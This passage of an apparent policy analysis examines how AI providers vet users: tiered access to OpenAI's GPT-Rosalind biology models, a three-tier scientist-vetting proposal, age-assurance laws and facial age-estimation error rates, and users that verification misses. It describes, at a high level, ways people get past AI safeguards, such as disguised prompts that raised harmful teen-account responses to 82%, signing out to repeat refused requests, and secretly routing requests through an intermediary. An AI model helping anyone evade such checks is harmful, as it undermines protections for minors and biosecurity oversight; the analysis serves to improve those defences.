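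GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life-science research. OpenAI launched it on April 16 for qualified business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11.

OpenAI judges applicants on whether their research has a clear public benefit, whether they have good governance and safety oversight, and whether they can keep access secure. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the earlier preview, also required organisations to give access only to people with an approved need and remove it promptly when that need ended. The person submitting the form had to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information.

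That check identifies the person who filled in the form, who may be an administrator. Scientists get access to the model through accounts that their organisation manages, so OpenAI relies on the organisation to choose them properly. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes some protection against mistakes. A verified owner or administrator must approve activation separately, and joining the approved workspace does not automatically give a colleague access to the model. If one university laboratory is approved, people in other departments do not get access just because they have a university email address.

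OpenAI offers two levels of access, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology, and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research users have the more powerful models. The lighter monitoring makes sense if the extra review gives OpenAI good reason to trust Research users, but it also applies to any dishonest person who passes that review.

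The main programmes exclude several groups with legitimate reasons to apply. Companies may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorised staff, so a start-up cannot build it into a product for outside laboratories. University laboratories without a larger OpenAI agreement can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, but only if they are in the United States. Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for access to GPT-Rosalind for teams building defences against outbreaks and attacks, accepts qualified applicants from any country. OpenAI has also given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine development.

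| Programme | What it opens | Who can apply | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Life-science professionals, through a vetted organisation | Probably scientists without an organisation |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work | Organisations whose mission fits the research | Individuals, and staff who lack authority to apply |
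| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | An existing Rosalind model, with stricter monitoring | Organisations with an OpenAI business agreement | Companies that want to resell access |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The most capable Rosalind models | The same organisations, after a further review | Organisations approved only for Discovery |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind without API access | Laboratories at US universities | University laboratories elsewhere |
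| Rosalind Biodefense | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | Qualified teams worldwide | Research without a defensive use |

### The three-tier proposal

All these programmes rely on an institution to say who its scientists are and what they do. *Know Your Scientist* sets out a three-tier system based on that reliance. The system is mainly for specialised design tools, but much of it could apply to a general model with its biology safeguards loosened.

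In Tier I, a scientist applies through their institution, and the provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts to vet applicants. The institution confirms the scientist's identity, role and purpose, and checks the scientist against government exclusion lists. Feldman and colleagues would let each provider set its own criteria for institutions and make them stricter for riskier models. A small model of protein sequences might require little more than an ordinary affiliation, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to institutions with a proven record of oversight.

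In Tier II, software screens what the model produces. One standard method compares a new genetic or protein sequence with databases of known ones and flags close matches to dangerous organisms. A human reviewer then compares the flagged result with the scientist's declared purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, so the reviewer would let the work continue. The reviewer would investigate further if the same sequences came from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy.

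Tier III checks for patterns over time. A single odd request might mean nothing, but repeated flags, unusual access times or a slow drift from the declared project could justify a review. A person, not the software, would decide whether to suspend the account.

The penalty for misuse is loss of access for the scientist and potentially the whole institution. Feldman and colleagues would also have providers share a list of people they have removed, so that someone banned from one service cannot move to another. This would make the penalty much stronger, but it would also spread one provider's mistakes to all the others. The proposal leaves appeals to each provider.

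The US already divides this work between the government and laboratories for dangerous physical samples. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which pathogens and toxins to control and runs security checks on people, while registered laboratories control daily access. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequence and the customer. Feldman and colleagues present checks on AI design tools as the same idea applied one step earlier.

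#### Why judge the scientist at all

They argue mainly that software cannot reliably predict from a sequence whether a new protein will be toxic or a new virus dangerous. Comparing a new sequence with a database of known threats works only when it resembles one of them, and a capable design tool can produce sequences that don't resemble any of them. A provider that judges requests only by their content must therefore either block a great deal of useful work or miss new dangers.

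Checking the scientist still gives the provider information, though it does not solve that prediction problem. A reviewer who knows the declared project can interpret an ambiguous result. A user whose name and employer are on record has more to fear from an investigation, and the provider knows whom to contact if something goes wrong.

Vetting can also make monitoring manageable. If a monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of honest users each month, a programme with 20,000 vetted scientists would produce about 200 false alarms, which a small team of biologists could review properly. With 200 million ordinary users, there would be about 2 million false alarms, too many for people to review individually.

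The argument is weaker for a chat assistant than for a protein design tool. An assistant often gives advice in words, and sequence comparison cannot screen written advice about laboratory technique. The provider still needs a text classifier for that, and the classifier has the same trouble telling good uses from bad ones that led the provider to check users. A vetted scientist's declared purpose can help settle doubtful cases, but only if someone at the provider or the institution reviews those cases.

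#### The insider with good credentials

An institution's assurance about a user offers the least protection against a real scientist who intends harm. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed every check of identity, employer and profession described here.

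AI companies have already had to judge users who look like professional researchers. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for Claude's help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed work would have altered how the virus spreads and evades immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (Kanchwala) reports five suspected cases of this kind.

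Some legitimate laboratories also alter viruses to study how they might evolve, but the cases are still evidence against relying on institutional vouching alone. Grant applicants usually have an employer who could vouch for them, and a state laboratory running a weapons programme would vouch for its own staff. Feldman and colleagues accept that their system is not a complete defence against a state that sets up front institutions, but they point out that banks have learned to trace customers who hide behind complicated ownership. Tracing ownership may expose a front company, but it is less useful for a public laboratory, because governments openly own many respectable ones, including OpenAI's partner Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

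Monitoring is the better, though partial, defense against insiders. It can catch a scientist whose requests stop matching the approved project, but it has much more trouble when harmful requests would also fit that project. In the influenza example, the reviewer clears the flagged sequences because the user develops influenza vaccines, and would clear them just as readily for a vaccine developer with bad intentions.

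A provider can narrow this gap by approving a specific project instead of a person's whole field. The vaccine developer might get help with one strain and a described set of experiments, but would need a second signature from the institution's safety officer to go further. That officer can ask questions the provider can't, such as whether the laboratory has ordered the materials and whether colleagues know about the work. Each added step slows honest scientists, so this level of control makes most sense for the few requests that could contribute to a pandemic.

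#### The researcher without an institution

Some competent biologists are self-employed, between jobs or working in community laboratories. Feldman and colleagues argue that few people in this position need tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, just as few need to handle live ones alone. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities but less so for much of what Fable 5 withholds, since a freelance toxicologist or a retired professor reviewing a paper might need help with work far less dangerous than designing a pathogen.

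The proposal would let an institution sponsor such people. The sponsor submits the request, vets the person and the project, and takes responsibility for supervising the work. If the person misuses the tool, the sponsor's standing suffers.

Sponsorship could give an independent researcher access, but only if somebody is willing to take the risk. A university gains little from vouching for an outsider and could lose access for its entire staff. Under terms like OpenAI's, it might also have to pay legal claims. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. This seems a weak sign, because a cautious legal department would probably refuse a harmless stranger too.

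A provider could make sponsorship more attractive by limiting the sponsor's liability. If the sponsor did the agreed checks honestly and reported problems promptly, it could keep its own access even if the outsider broke the rules. The provider could also start the outsider on a lower tier with closer monitoring, as OpenAI does with Discovery, and extend access after some months of ordinary use.

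#### Institutions in poorer countries

Under the proposal, the signs of a trustworthy institution include a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight, a compliance record and an existing relationship with the provider. A large American university has all of these, but a public health laboratory in a poorer country may have none, even if it does excellent work on a virus that is making people ill nearby. Chikungunya, for example, is mainly a tropical disease, so many of the scientists with the best reasons to study it work far from the institutions that AI companies know.

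OpenAI's conditions create similar problems. A small laboratory may have good scientists but no named insider-threat lead, no modern system for managing accounts and no lawyer to review an indemnity. GPT-Rosalind has been available worldwide since September, but the laboratory still needs a business agreement and must pay to use it. The Academic Plan's free seats go only to US universities.

Sponsorship could also help here. A university in London could vouch for a partner laboratory in Dhaka, and an international body such as the vaccine coalition could vouch for many laboratories at once. But the Dhaka scientists would then depend on a foreign partner's goodwill. They might lose access when a joint grant ended, and they might find it hard to pursue questions that don't interest the partner.

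Providers could reduce this dependence by accepting other evidence that someone competent reviews a laboratory's dangerous experiments and can stop them. A national health ministry or a regional network of laboratories might be able to confirm this even if the laboratory has no American-style committee. Stricter monitoring could make up for some of the remaining uncertainty while the laboratory builds a record. Providers would have to pay for reviewers who know the region and its languages, since someone who has never heard of a laboratory may mistake its obscurity for a warning sign.

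## Telling minors from adults

A provider can ask a university whether someone is a virologist, but usually nobody can vouch for a user's age in the same way. Providers also face the question of age for almost every user, not just a few thousand scientists. Some laws require a provider to find out whether a user is a child, while others create duties only once it knows.

### Duties that begin when a provider knows

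The main US children's privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), protects children under 13. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent to collect a child's personal information if its service is directed to children, or if it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. A general chat assistant is not directed to children, so its provider does not have to investigate anyone's age. The provider has actual knowledge if a 12-year-old enters their true birth date, but normally not if the child enters a date in 1990.

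California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs, and some general assistants may fit that definition. Every operator needs a procedure for conversations about suicide. The duties specific to children apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

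Rules like these give a provider a reason not to estimate its users' ages, because without estimates it will rarely know that a user is a child, and each account it flags may bring new duties. It is unclear whether a prediction that someone is probably under 18 counts as knowledge. A provider that acts on such a prediction should assume that it does, because it could hardly tell a court that it did not know about a minor it had moved to a teen version.

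From January 1, 2027, California's AB 1043 will make it harder for app developers to claim they don't know a user's age. Operating system makers will have to ask for the user's age or birth date during device setup, then tell apps which of four age bands the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Developers will have to request this signal, and the law will treat them as having actual knowledge of the age band they receive. A developer with clear and convincing evidence of a different age must rely on that evidence instead. The law doesn't require anyone to check the age that a parent or child enters.

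### Duties to find out

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods such as facial age estimation and photo ID, but not self-declaration.

The Online Safety Act fits chatbots awkwardly because Parliament wrote most of it for social media and search engines. Ofcom says the Act covers a chatbot that searches the web, lets users share content with each other or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these may fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, but those rules are separate from the duty to check ages. A service that the Act covers cannot conclude that it is closed to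 children unless it uses highly effective age checks, so asking users to tick a box confirming they are 18 would not be enough.

Australia's codes deal with companion chatbots directly. The industry drafted the codes and eSafety, the national online safety regulator, registered them, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Most of the rules took effect on March 9, 2026, but some age checks by search engines and app stores have later deadlines, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*. A companion chatbot must either stop generating material such as sexually explicit content or use appropriate age assurance. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* states that the checks must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable". eSafety says a company that disobeys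 a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The Australian approach lets a provider restrict the content either for everyone or by age. A company that blocks sexual content entirely doesn't need to collect evidence of age for that purpose, but one that wants to sell it to adults has to pay for age checks.

In the United States, the proposed GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). As introduced in October 2025, the bill required companies to verify the age of every chatbot user and did not accept a typed birth date as proof.

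ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill would take the decision away from parents and keep teenagers from AI companions that could act as tutors or coaches. It describes these companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Many general assistants do some of that, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how regulators interpret "designed". Civil liberties groups also consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, and any law of this kind would probably face a constitutional challenge.

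The bill was still awaiting a vote of the full Senate at the end of June and does not appear to have become law since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed a broader package 267 to 117 after removing a "duty of care" that senators consider essential. A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Meanwhile, states are writing their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

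| Law | Age limit | Must the provider find out a user's age? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | 13 | No, unless the service is directed to children | In force |
| SB 243 (California) | 18 | No; the duties specific to minors need knowledge | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1043 (California) | 13, 16 and 18 | It must request a signal from the device or app store | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
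| GUARD Act (US) | 18 | Yes | Passed by committee; apparently not enacted |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | 18 | Yes, if it allows the most harmful kinds of content | In force; age checks since July 2025 |
| Age-Restricted Material Codes (Australia) | 18 | Yes, unless it blocks the restricted content for everyone | Mostly in force since March 2026 |

### Five ways to estimate or prove an age

A declared birth date is the cheapest evidence, but it works only for children who tell the truth.

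Providers can predict age from behaviour by looking for patterns that distinguish younger users from older ones. ChatGPT's system considers conversation topics, active hours, how long an account has existed, how its use changes over time and the age the user gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Prediction requires nothing from the user, and the provider can repeat it as evidence accumulates. It is probably weakest just after sign-up, when there is little history. It can also confuse people of different ages who do similar things. For example, a parent who asks about algebra homework every weekday evening may look like a pupil.

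Facial age estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The model estimates a person's age from a selfie, for example as 21.4 years, without identifying them. The service also needs to check that a live person is in front of the camera, since a child could otherwise hold up a photograph of an adult.

An official document gives an exact birth date, so it alone among the five methods can reliably separate someone aged 17 years and 11 months from someone who has just turned 18. But many teenagers and some adults have no suitable document, and many who do are reluctant to show it to a chatbot company. Some newer credentials can prove that a person is over 18 without revealing anything else.

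A phone or app store can pass an age band to every app on the device. Apple and Google already offer such signals, and AB 1043 will make them compulsory in California. The parent enters the child's age once instead of for each service, and the app never receives an identity document. But the signal describes the person named during setup. A child using a parent's old phone may appear to be an adult, and someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may not produce a signal.

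### What tests of facial estimation have found

Facial estimation has by far the best public test data of these methods. NIST continually evaluates prototypes that companies submit. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested these prototypes on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The figures below come from the August 2025 update.

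The evaluation uses a policy from alcohol sales called "Challenge 25". The software accepts anyone it estimates to be at least 25 and sends everyone else for another check, even though the legal limit is 18. The seven-year gap allows for estimation errors. A false acceptance here means that the software estimated a person under 18 to be 25 or older.

| Algorithm | 14-year-olds accepted at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted at 28 | Adults sent for another check at 25 |
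|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second entry) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Yoti (third entry) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% |

The choice of supplier matters a lot because the worst algorithm accepted more than half of the 17-year-olds, while the best accepted about one in 50. A vendor could report a low error rate by testing mostly 14-year-olds, although 17-year-olds are much harder to catch and probably more likely to try to pass as adults.

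The figures in the last column look low for a policy that challenges every young adult, because NIST gave equal weight to each age from 18 to 71. A perfect estimator would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of those 54 ages, or 13%. Yoti's figure of 9.2% is lower because its software overestimated the ages of some young adults, as it did with some teenagers. A chat service whose users are mostly in their twenties would challenge a much larger share of them.

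#### Differences by sex, origin and skin tone

Most of the algorithms overestimated girls' ages more often than boys'. Among 17-year-olds, Yoti's third entry accepted about 11% of girls and 1.2% of boys born in East Africa, 12% of girls and 2.0% of boys born in East Asia, and 5% of girls and 0.6% of boys born in Eastern Europe. Regula's algorithm did better overall, accepting none of the Eastern European boys, but it still accepted 7% of the East African girls. One algorithm from Neurotechnology instead accepted more boys than girls from East Africa, 76% compared with 39%.

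These errors leave some groups of children less protected than others. They also inconvenience adults unevenly, since those who look older than they are pass the selfie check more easily.

NIST does not report results by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity, because estimating skin tone from photographs is unreliable and software may respond to many other features of a face. A provider that needs to know how well its check works for darker-skinned users therefore has to ask its supplier or run its own test.

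The newest algorithms seem to be improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps and average errors fell among new entries in the May 2026 results. Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%. The article does not specify which ages that figure covers, so it should not be compared with the table's results for 17-year-olds. Entrust's software wrongly challenged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that ROC's new algorithm in the February update had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry for that group.

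A selfie check on a website will probably do worse than these tests suggest. NIST used stored photographs, many from offices with standard lighting, and errors rose as image quality fell. It did not test make-up, disguises or attempts to fool the camera, which a 16-year-old might try.

#### Australia's technology trial

The Australian government commissioned a broader trial in 2025, before its minimum age of 16 for social media took effect. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, including document checks, parental controls and facial age estimation. It concluded that age assurance could be private, robust and effective, but that no single method suited every situation.

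The trial found that facial estimation was broadly consistent across groups, though somewhat less accurate for non-Caucasian users and for women and girls close to an age threshold. It also found that Indigenous people were poorly represented in the systems' training data. During the trial, the broadcaster ABC reported that tests on school students had estimated age to within 18 months in 85% of cases. That is good for an estimate from a photograph, but errors of that size would still put many children near a legal limit on the wrong side of it.

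Neither NIST nor the Australian trial measured the behavioural prediction that ChatGPT relies on to find minors in the first place.

### How a threshold divides the errors

Suppose a facial estimation system is right on average, and its estimates are spread normally around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years. If *a* is the true age and *T* the threshold, the chance of passing is

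P(pass) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 3),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For a 17-year-old and a threshold of 18, the threshold is only a third of a standard deviation above the true age, so about 37% pass. Raising the threshold to 25 puts it 2.67 standard deviations above, and about 0.4% pass.

| True age | Pass at 18 | Pass at 21 | Pass at 25 |
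|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| 17 | 37% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 4.8% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

Setting the selfie check's threshold at 25 nearly eliminates false acceptances, but about 95% of 20-year-olds fail and must prove their age another way, usually with a document. For them, the selfie usually just adds a step before an ID check. A threshold of 21 is a compromise, but it still lets through one 17-year-old in 11 and fails most 20-year-olds.

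The assumed spread is realistic for a good system. It implies an average error of 2.4 years, and the better algorithms in NIST's August 2025 results had average errors of 2.2 to 2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration office photographs. But the normal curve underestimates how often large errors occur. Idemia's algorithm accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, about five times the 0.4% in the example. Real systems also consistently overestimate the ages of some groups, which a single normal curve doesn't capture. A provider should set its threshold using measured error rates for each group and treat a supplier's average error as a rough guide at most.

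The right threshold also depends on what happens to people who fail. A high threshold does limited harm if they can show a passport or keep using a restricted version, but each false rejection is much more serious if a user with no document loses the account.

### ChatGPT's predictions

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get a restricted version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI also uses this version when it is unsure of a user's age. An adult placed there by mistake keeps the account and can ask to verify their age with a selfie or, in some countries, a document. Users in Italy may need both.

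OpenAI has published no error rate for these predictions. The best available figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in March that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats that figure and an estimate of about 100 million weekly users under 18. Multiplying the two to get 12 million misclassified minors is probably too simple, because some of the 100 million gave their true age and need no prediction, and the system may have improved since.

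The 12% figure became public because of a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI's own panel of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and in early March the company postponed it indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. The postponement limits the harm from mistaking teenagers for adults. While the adult version differs from the teen version mainly in how it handles violence and diets, a 16-year-old mistaken for an adult gets somewhat less protection. Adult mode would also give that teenager access to erotica, which several countries require companies to keep from children.

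There is no published figure for how many adults have been wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from "more than a few" adult subscribers, some of whom said they would rather cancel than upload a selfie. These complaints can't show how common the error is, but because adults far outnumber minors on most services, even a low error rate would affect many people.

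#### Getting back the adult version

The check that restores adult access can let through many of the minors the prediction system catches. Suppose the system misses 12% of 17-year-olds who lied about their birth date, and all the rest try the selfie check from the earlier example. With a threshold of 18, 37% of the rest would pass, so about 45% of the whole group would get the adult version. With a threshold of 25, just over 12% of the whole group would get it. Neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's gives the threshold its verification firm uses. NIST's August 2025 results include no algorithm from Persona, the firm that runs OpenAI's check, although Persona might license one from another company.

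OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. This keeps verified adults from being repeatedly misclassified as minors. It also means that a teenager who persuades an older sibling to take the selfie won't be flagged again, even if later conversations about school exams suggest that the user is a minor. OpenAI could keep running the prediction on verified accounts and act only on very strong evidence, but some adults would then have to prove their age twice.

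Parents can do little to correct an error about their child's age. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a parent with a linked account may receive a notice that teen protections are about to end. If the child is really 15, the parent cannot verify this for the child and can only encourage the child to do it. The teenager has little reason to cooperate. A parent's word is not proof, but accepting it when a parent says a child is under 18 would carry little risk, since the worst outcome is that an 18-year-old has to verify their age.

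The prediction also does little about children under 13, whom OpenAI's terms exclude and COPPA protects. The age category in a user's settings shows only whether the user is under 18 or an adult, so an 11-year-old whom the system correctly identifies as a minor would presumably get the version meant for teenagers.

#### Whether the restricted version protects teenagers

Identifying a minor helps only if the restricted version is safer, which it is designed to be. It limits sensitive content, discourages students from having it do their homework, reminds them to take breaks, and is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

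Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for families, rated the teen version of ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" in an October report covered in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said that the teen version did not behave very differently from the previous version in alerting parents, avoiding the role of a friend or helping with learning.

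In December, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published tests of teen accounts in four countries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful responses rose to 82% after the researchers disguised risky prompts, and that parental alerts were inconsistent. An account set up for a 13-year-old received a zero-calorie meal plan. The 82% rate applies to users who try to get around the safeguards, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary teenager's conversations. But some of the teenagers most at risk, such as those hiding an eating disorder, may well disguise their prompts.

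ChatGPT already had the right age band for accounts like these, so a more accurate age check would not have changed the results. OpenAI has begun publishing its own tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s, which will help outsiders only if the tests include disguised prompts like these.

### Claude's adults-only rule

Anthropic does not offer a teen version of Claude, and users must confirm that they are 18 or over when they create an account. When Anthropic disables a suspected minor's account, it emails the user a link to Yoti, where they can verify their age with a facial estimate, an identity document or Yoti's app, which can share proof that they are over 18. Anthropic restores the account if the user passes.

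Anthropic has published no figures for how many accounts it disables, how many of their owners turn out to be adults or how many minors it misses. It also does not explain what it treats as a sign that a user is under 18. A user who writes "I'm in tenth grade" is probably a minor, but an adult novelist might write the same sentence for a character.

The two designs distribute the harm from mistakes differently.

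| What happens | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The provider misses a minor | The minor gets the adult version | The minor gets the only version, designed for adults |
| The provider identifies a minor | The minor keeps a restricted version | The minor loses the account |
| The provider flags an adult by mistake | The adult has a restricted version until verified | The adult has no access until verified |

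If the selfie check uses a threshold of 25, a 20-year-old student will almost certainly fail it. If she also has no passport or driving licence, she can still revise for an exam with ChatGPT's teen version, but she may lose her Claude account and her past work in it. The risk of shutting out adults like her gives Anthropic a reason to disable accounts only on strong evidence, which lets more minors stay.

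Closing an identified minor's account keeps them away from a product that Anthropic has not designed for children, at least until they open another account or move to a service with weaker safeguards. ChatGPT keeps the teenager on a service with parental controls and crisis alerts, but this helps only if those features work, and the recent tests are discouraging. Because a false flag harms the user less on ChatGPT, OpenAI can flag people on weaker evidence.

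A provider could combine the designs by moving suspected minors to a restricted version first and closing their accounts only after confirming that they are underage. Even a company that wants no underage users could do this if it gave users a short deadline to verify their age. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor would then not lose the tool overnight.

### Companion chatbots and enforcement

Providers of companion chatbots have a stronger reason to check ages, because the chatbots are designed for emotional or romantic conversation and some will produce sexual content. For a long time, many providers barely checked. In March 2026, eSafety published a review of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* says the review found that most of them relied on users to declare their own age.

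Pressure from regulators seems to have had some effect. In October 2025, eSafety sent the four companies legal notices demanding information, and some then improved their age checks. That same month, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, although US lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had also given it a strong reason to act.

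Regulators have so far mainly fined smaller companies. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check. In the UK, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check ages on a site that used AI to create fake nude images.

The larger providers face investigations and lawsuits. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* notes that the FTC was examining how OpenAI's chatbots affect children and that the company faced several wrongful-death suits, including one over a teenage boy's suicide. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

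Regulators have mostly published requirements, and companies mostly describe their methods. TechRepublic reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia as belonging to under-16s. That figure does not show how many of the account holders were really 16 or older, or how many under-16s Meta missed. A regulator could require each provider to test its system on users whose ages it has confirmed, and to publish how often it makes each type of error by age, sex and ethnic group. The sample should include people who did not volunteer to verify their age, because a teenager trying to pass as an adult is unlikely to volunteer.

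## Users whom verification does not reach

An age check tests only the person who takes it, on the day they take it, so even a perfectly accurate one would miss a 12-year-old who uses a parent's verified account. Many people who use a model never take a check, because they have no account, use someone else's, or reach the model through a company that doesn't tell the provider who they are.

| Who escapes the check | Rules most likely to fail | What a provider could see |
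|---|---|---|
| People who never sign in | Age, nationality, sanctions on named people | Location, device and the requests themselves |
| End users behind another business | All of them | Requests that do not fit the customer's stated business |
| People using someone else's account | Age, biology and cybersecurity access | Distant logins close together, or more use than one person could manage |
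| People whose status has changed | Sanctions, nationality, professional access | Often nothing; sometimes a new entry on a list |
| Holders of fraudulent accounts | Limits by country and ownership | Many accounts with the same payment details or timing |
| Users of open-weight models | All of them | Nothing |

### People who never sign in

A provider can limit what the model does for everyone who has not signed in. This is nearly enough for biology and cybersecurity, because if the signed-out version offers nothing that requires approval, the provider doesn't need to know whether a visitor is a virologist. The same approach works for age if the signed-out version is at least as strict as the version for teenagers.

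It fails for sanctions on named people, because any service to them breaks the rule and a signed-out visitor gives no name to screen. It also fails for a limit on all foreign persons, like the one behind the June shutdown, unless the provider removes the restricted model from its signed-out service. The clearest warning sign is probably a user who is refused while signed in, then signs out and repeats the request from the same device.

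### From an employee to the model provider

Suppose a factory in Ohio employs a 17-year-old apprentice who is a Canadian citizen. A milling machine starts to vibrate, and she asks for advice in a maintenance app that a software company sells to factories. The app sends her question to an AI model that the software company rents through a cloud platform. The model's provider has a contract with the platform but not with the software company, the factory or the apprentice.

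| Party | What it normally holds | Does it know her age? | Does it know her nationality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Personnel and payroll records | Yes | Perhaps, if she showed a passport or needed a visa |
| Software company | Her name, work email and employer | No | No |
| Cloud platform | The software company's account and its server's address | No | No |
| Model provider | At most, the text of the question | No | No |

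The provider has to apply the rule, even though it knows the least about the user. The factory knows the most about her, but its managers may never have read the provider's terms.

Contracts can connect the two. The provider requires the cloud platform to impose a limit on its customers, the platform writes that limit into its contract with the software company, and the software company writes it into its contract with the factory. The factory then checks which employees are eligible and sends back only a yes or a no. If the model is for adults only, the factory does not give the apprentice access to the AI feature. If the rule excludes foreign persons, the factory also has to find out whether she is a US permanent resident. Nobody else in the chain needs to see her birth date or passport.

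Each extra company makes this less reliable. If three companies each pass the duty on properly 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the rule reaches the apprentice only about 86% of the time. A contract can make the software company pay for a mistake, but the provider may still be liable, for instance under US sanctions law.

If the provider can see only the software company's account, it has to either tolerate one user's misuse or cut off every factory that uses the app. The software company can avoid this by giving each user a permanent random code and attaching it to their requests. The provider still doesn't learn who the user is, but it can notice a pattern in one user's requests and ask the software company to block that user.

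Some intermediaries remove this kind of information. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) about aggregators, services that sell access to many companies' models and automatically hide data about the user.

In the most extreme cases, end users do not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Because Moonshot hid the arrangement from both Anthropic and its customers, no contract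 could have bound that customer to Anthropic's rules.

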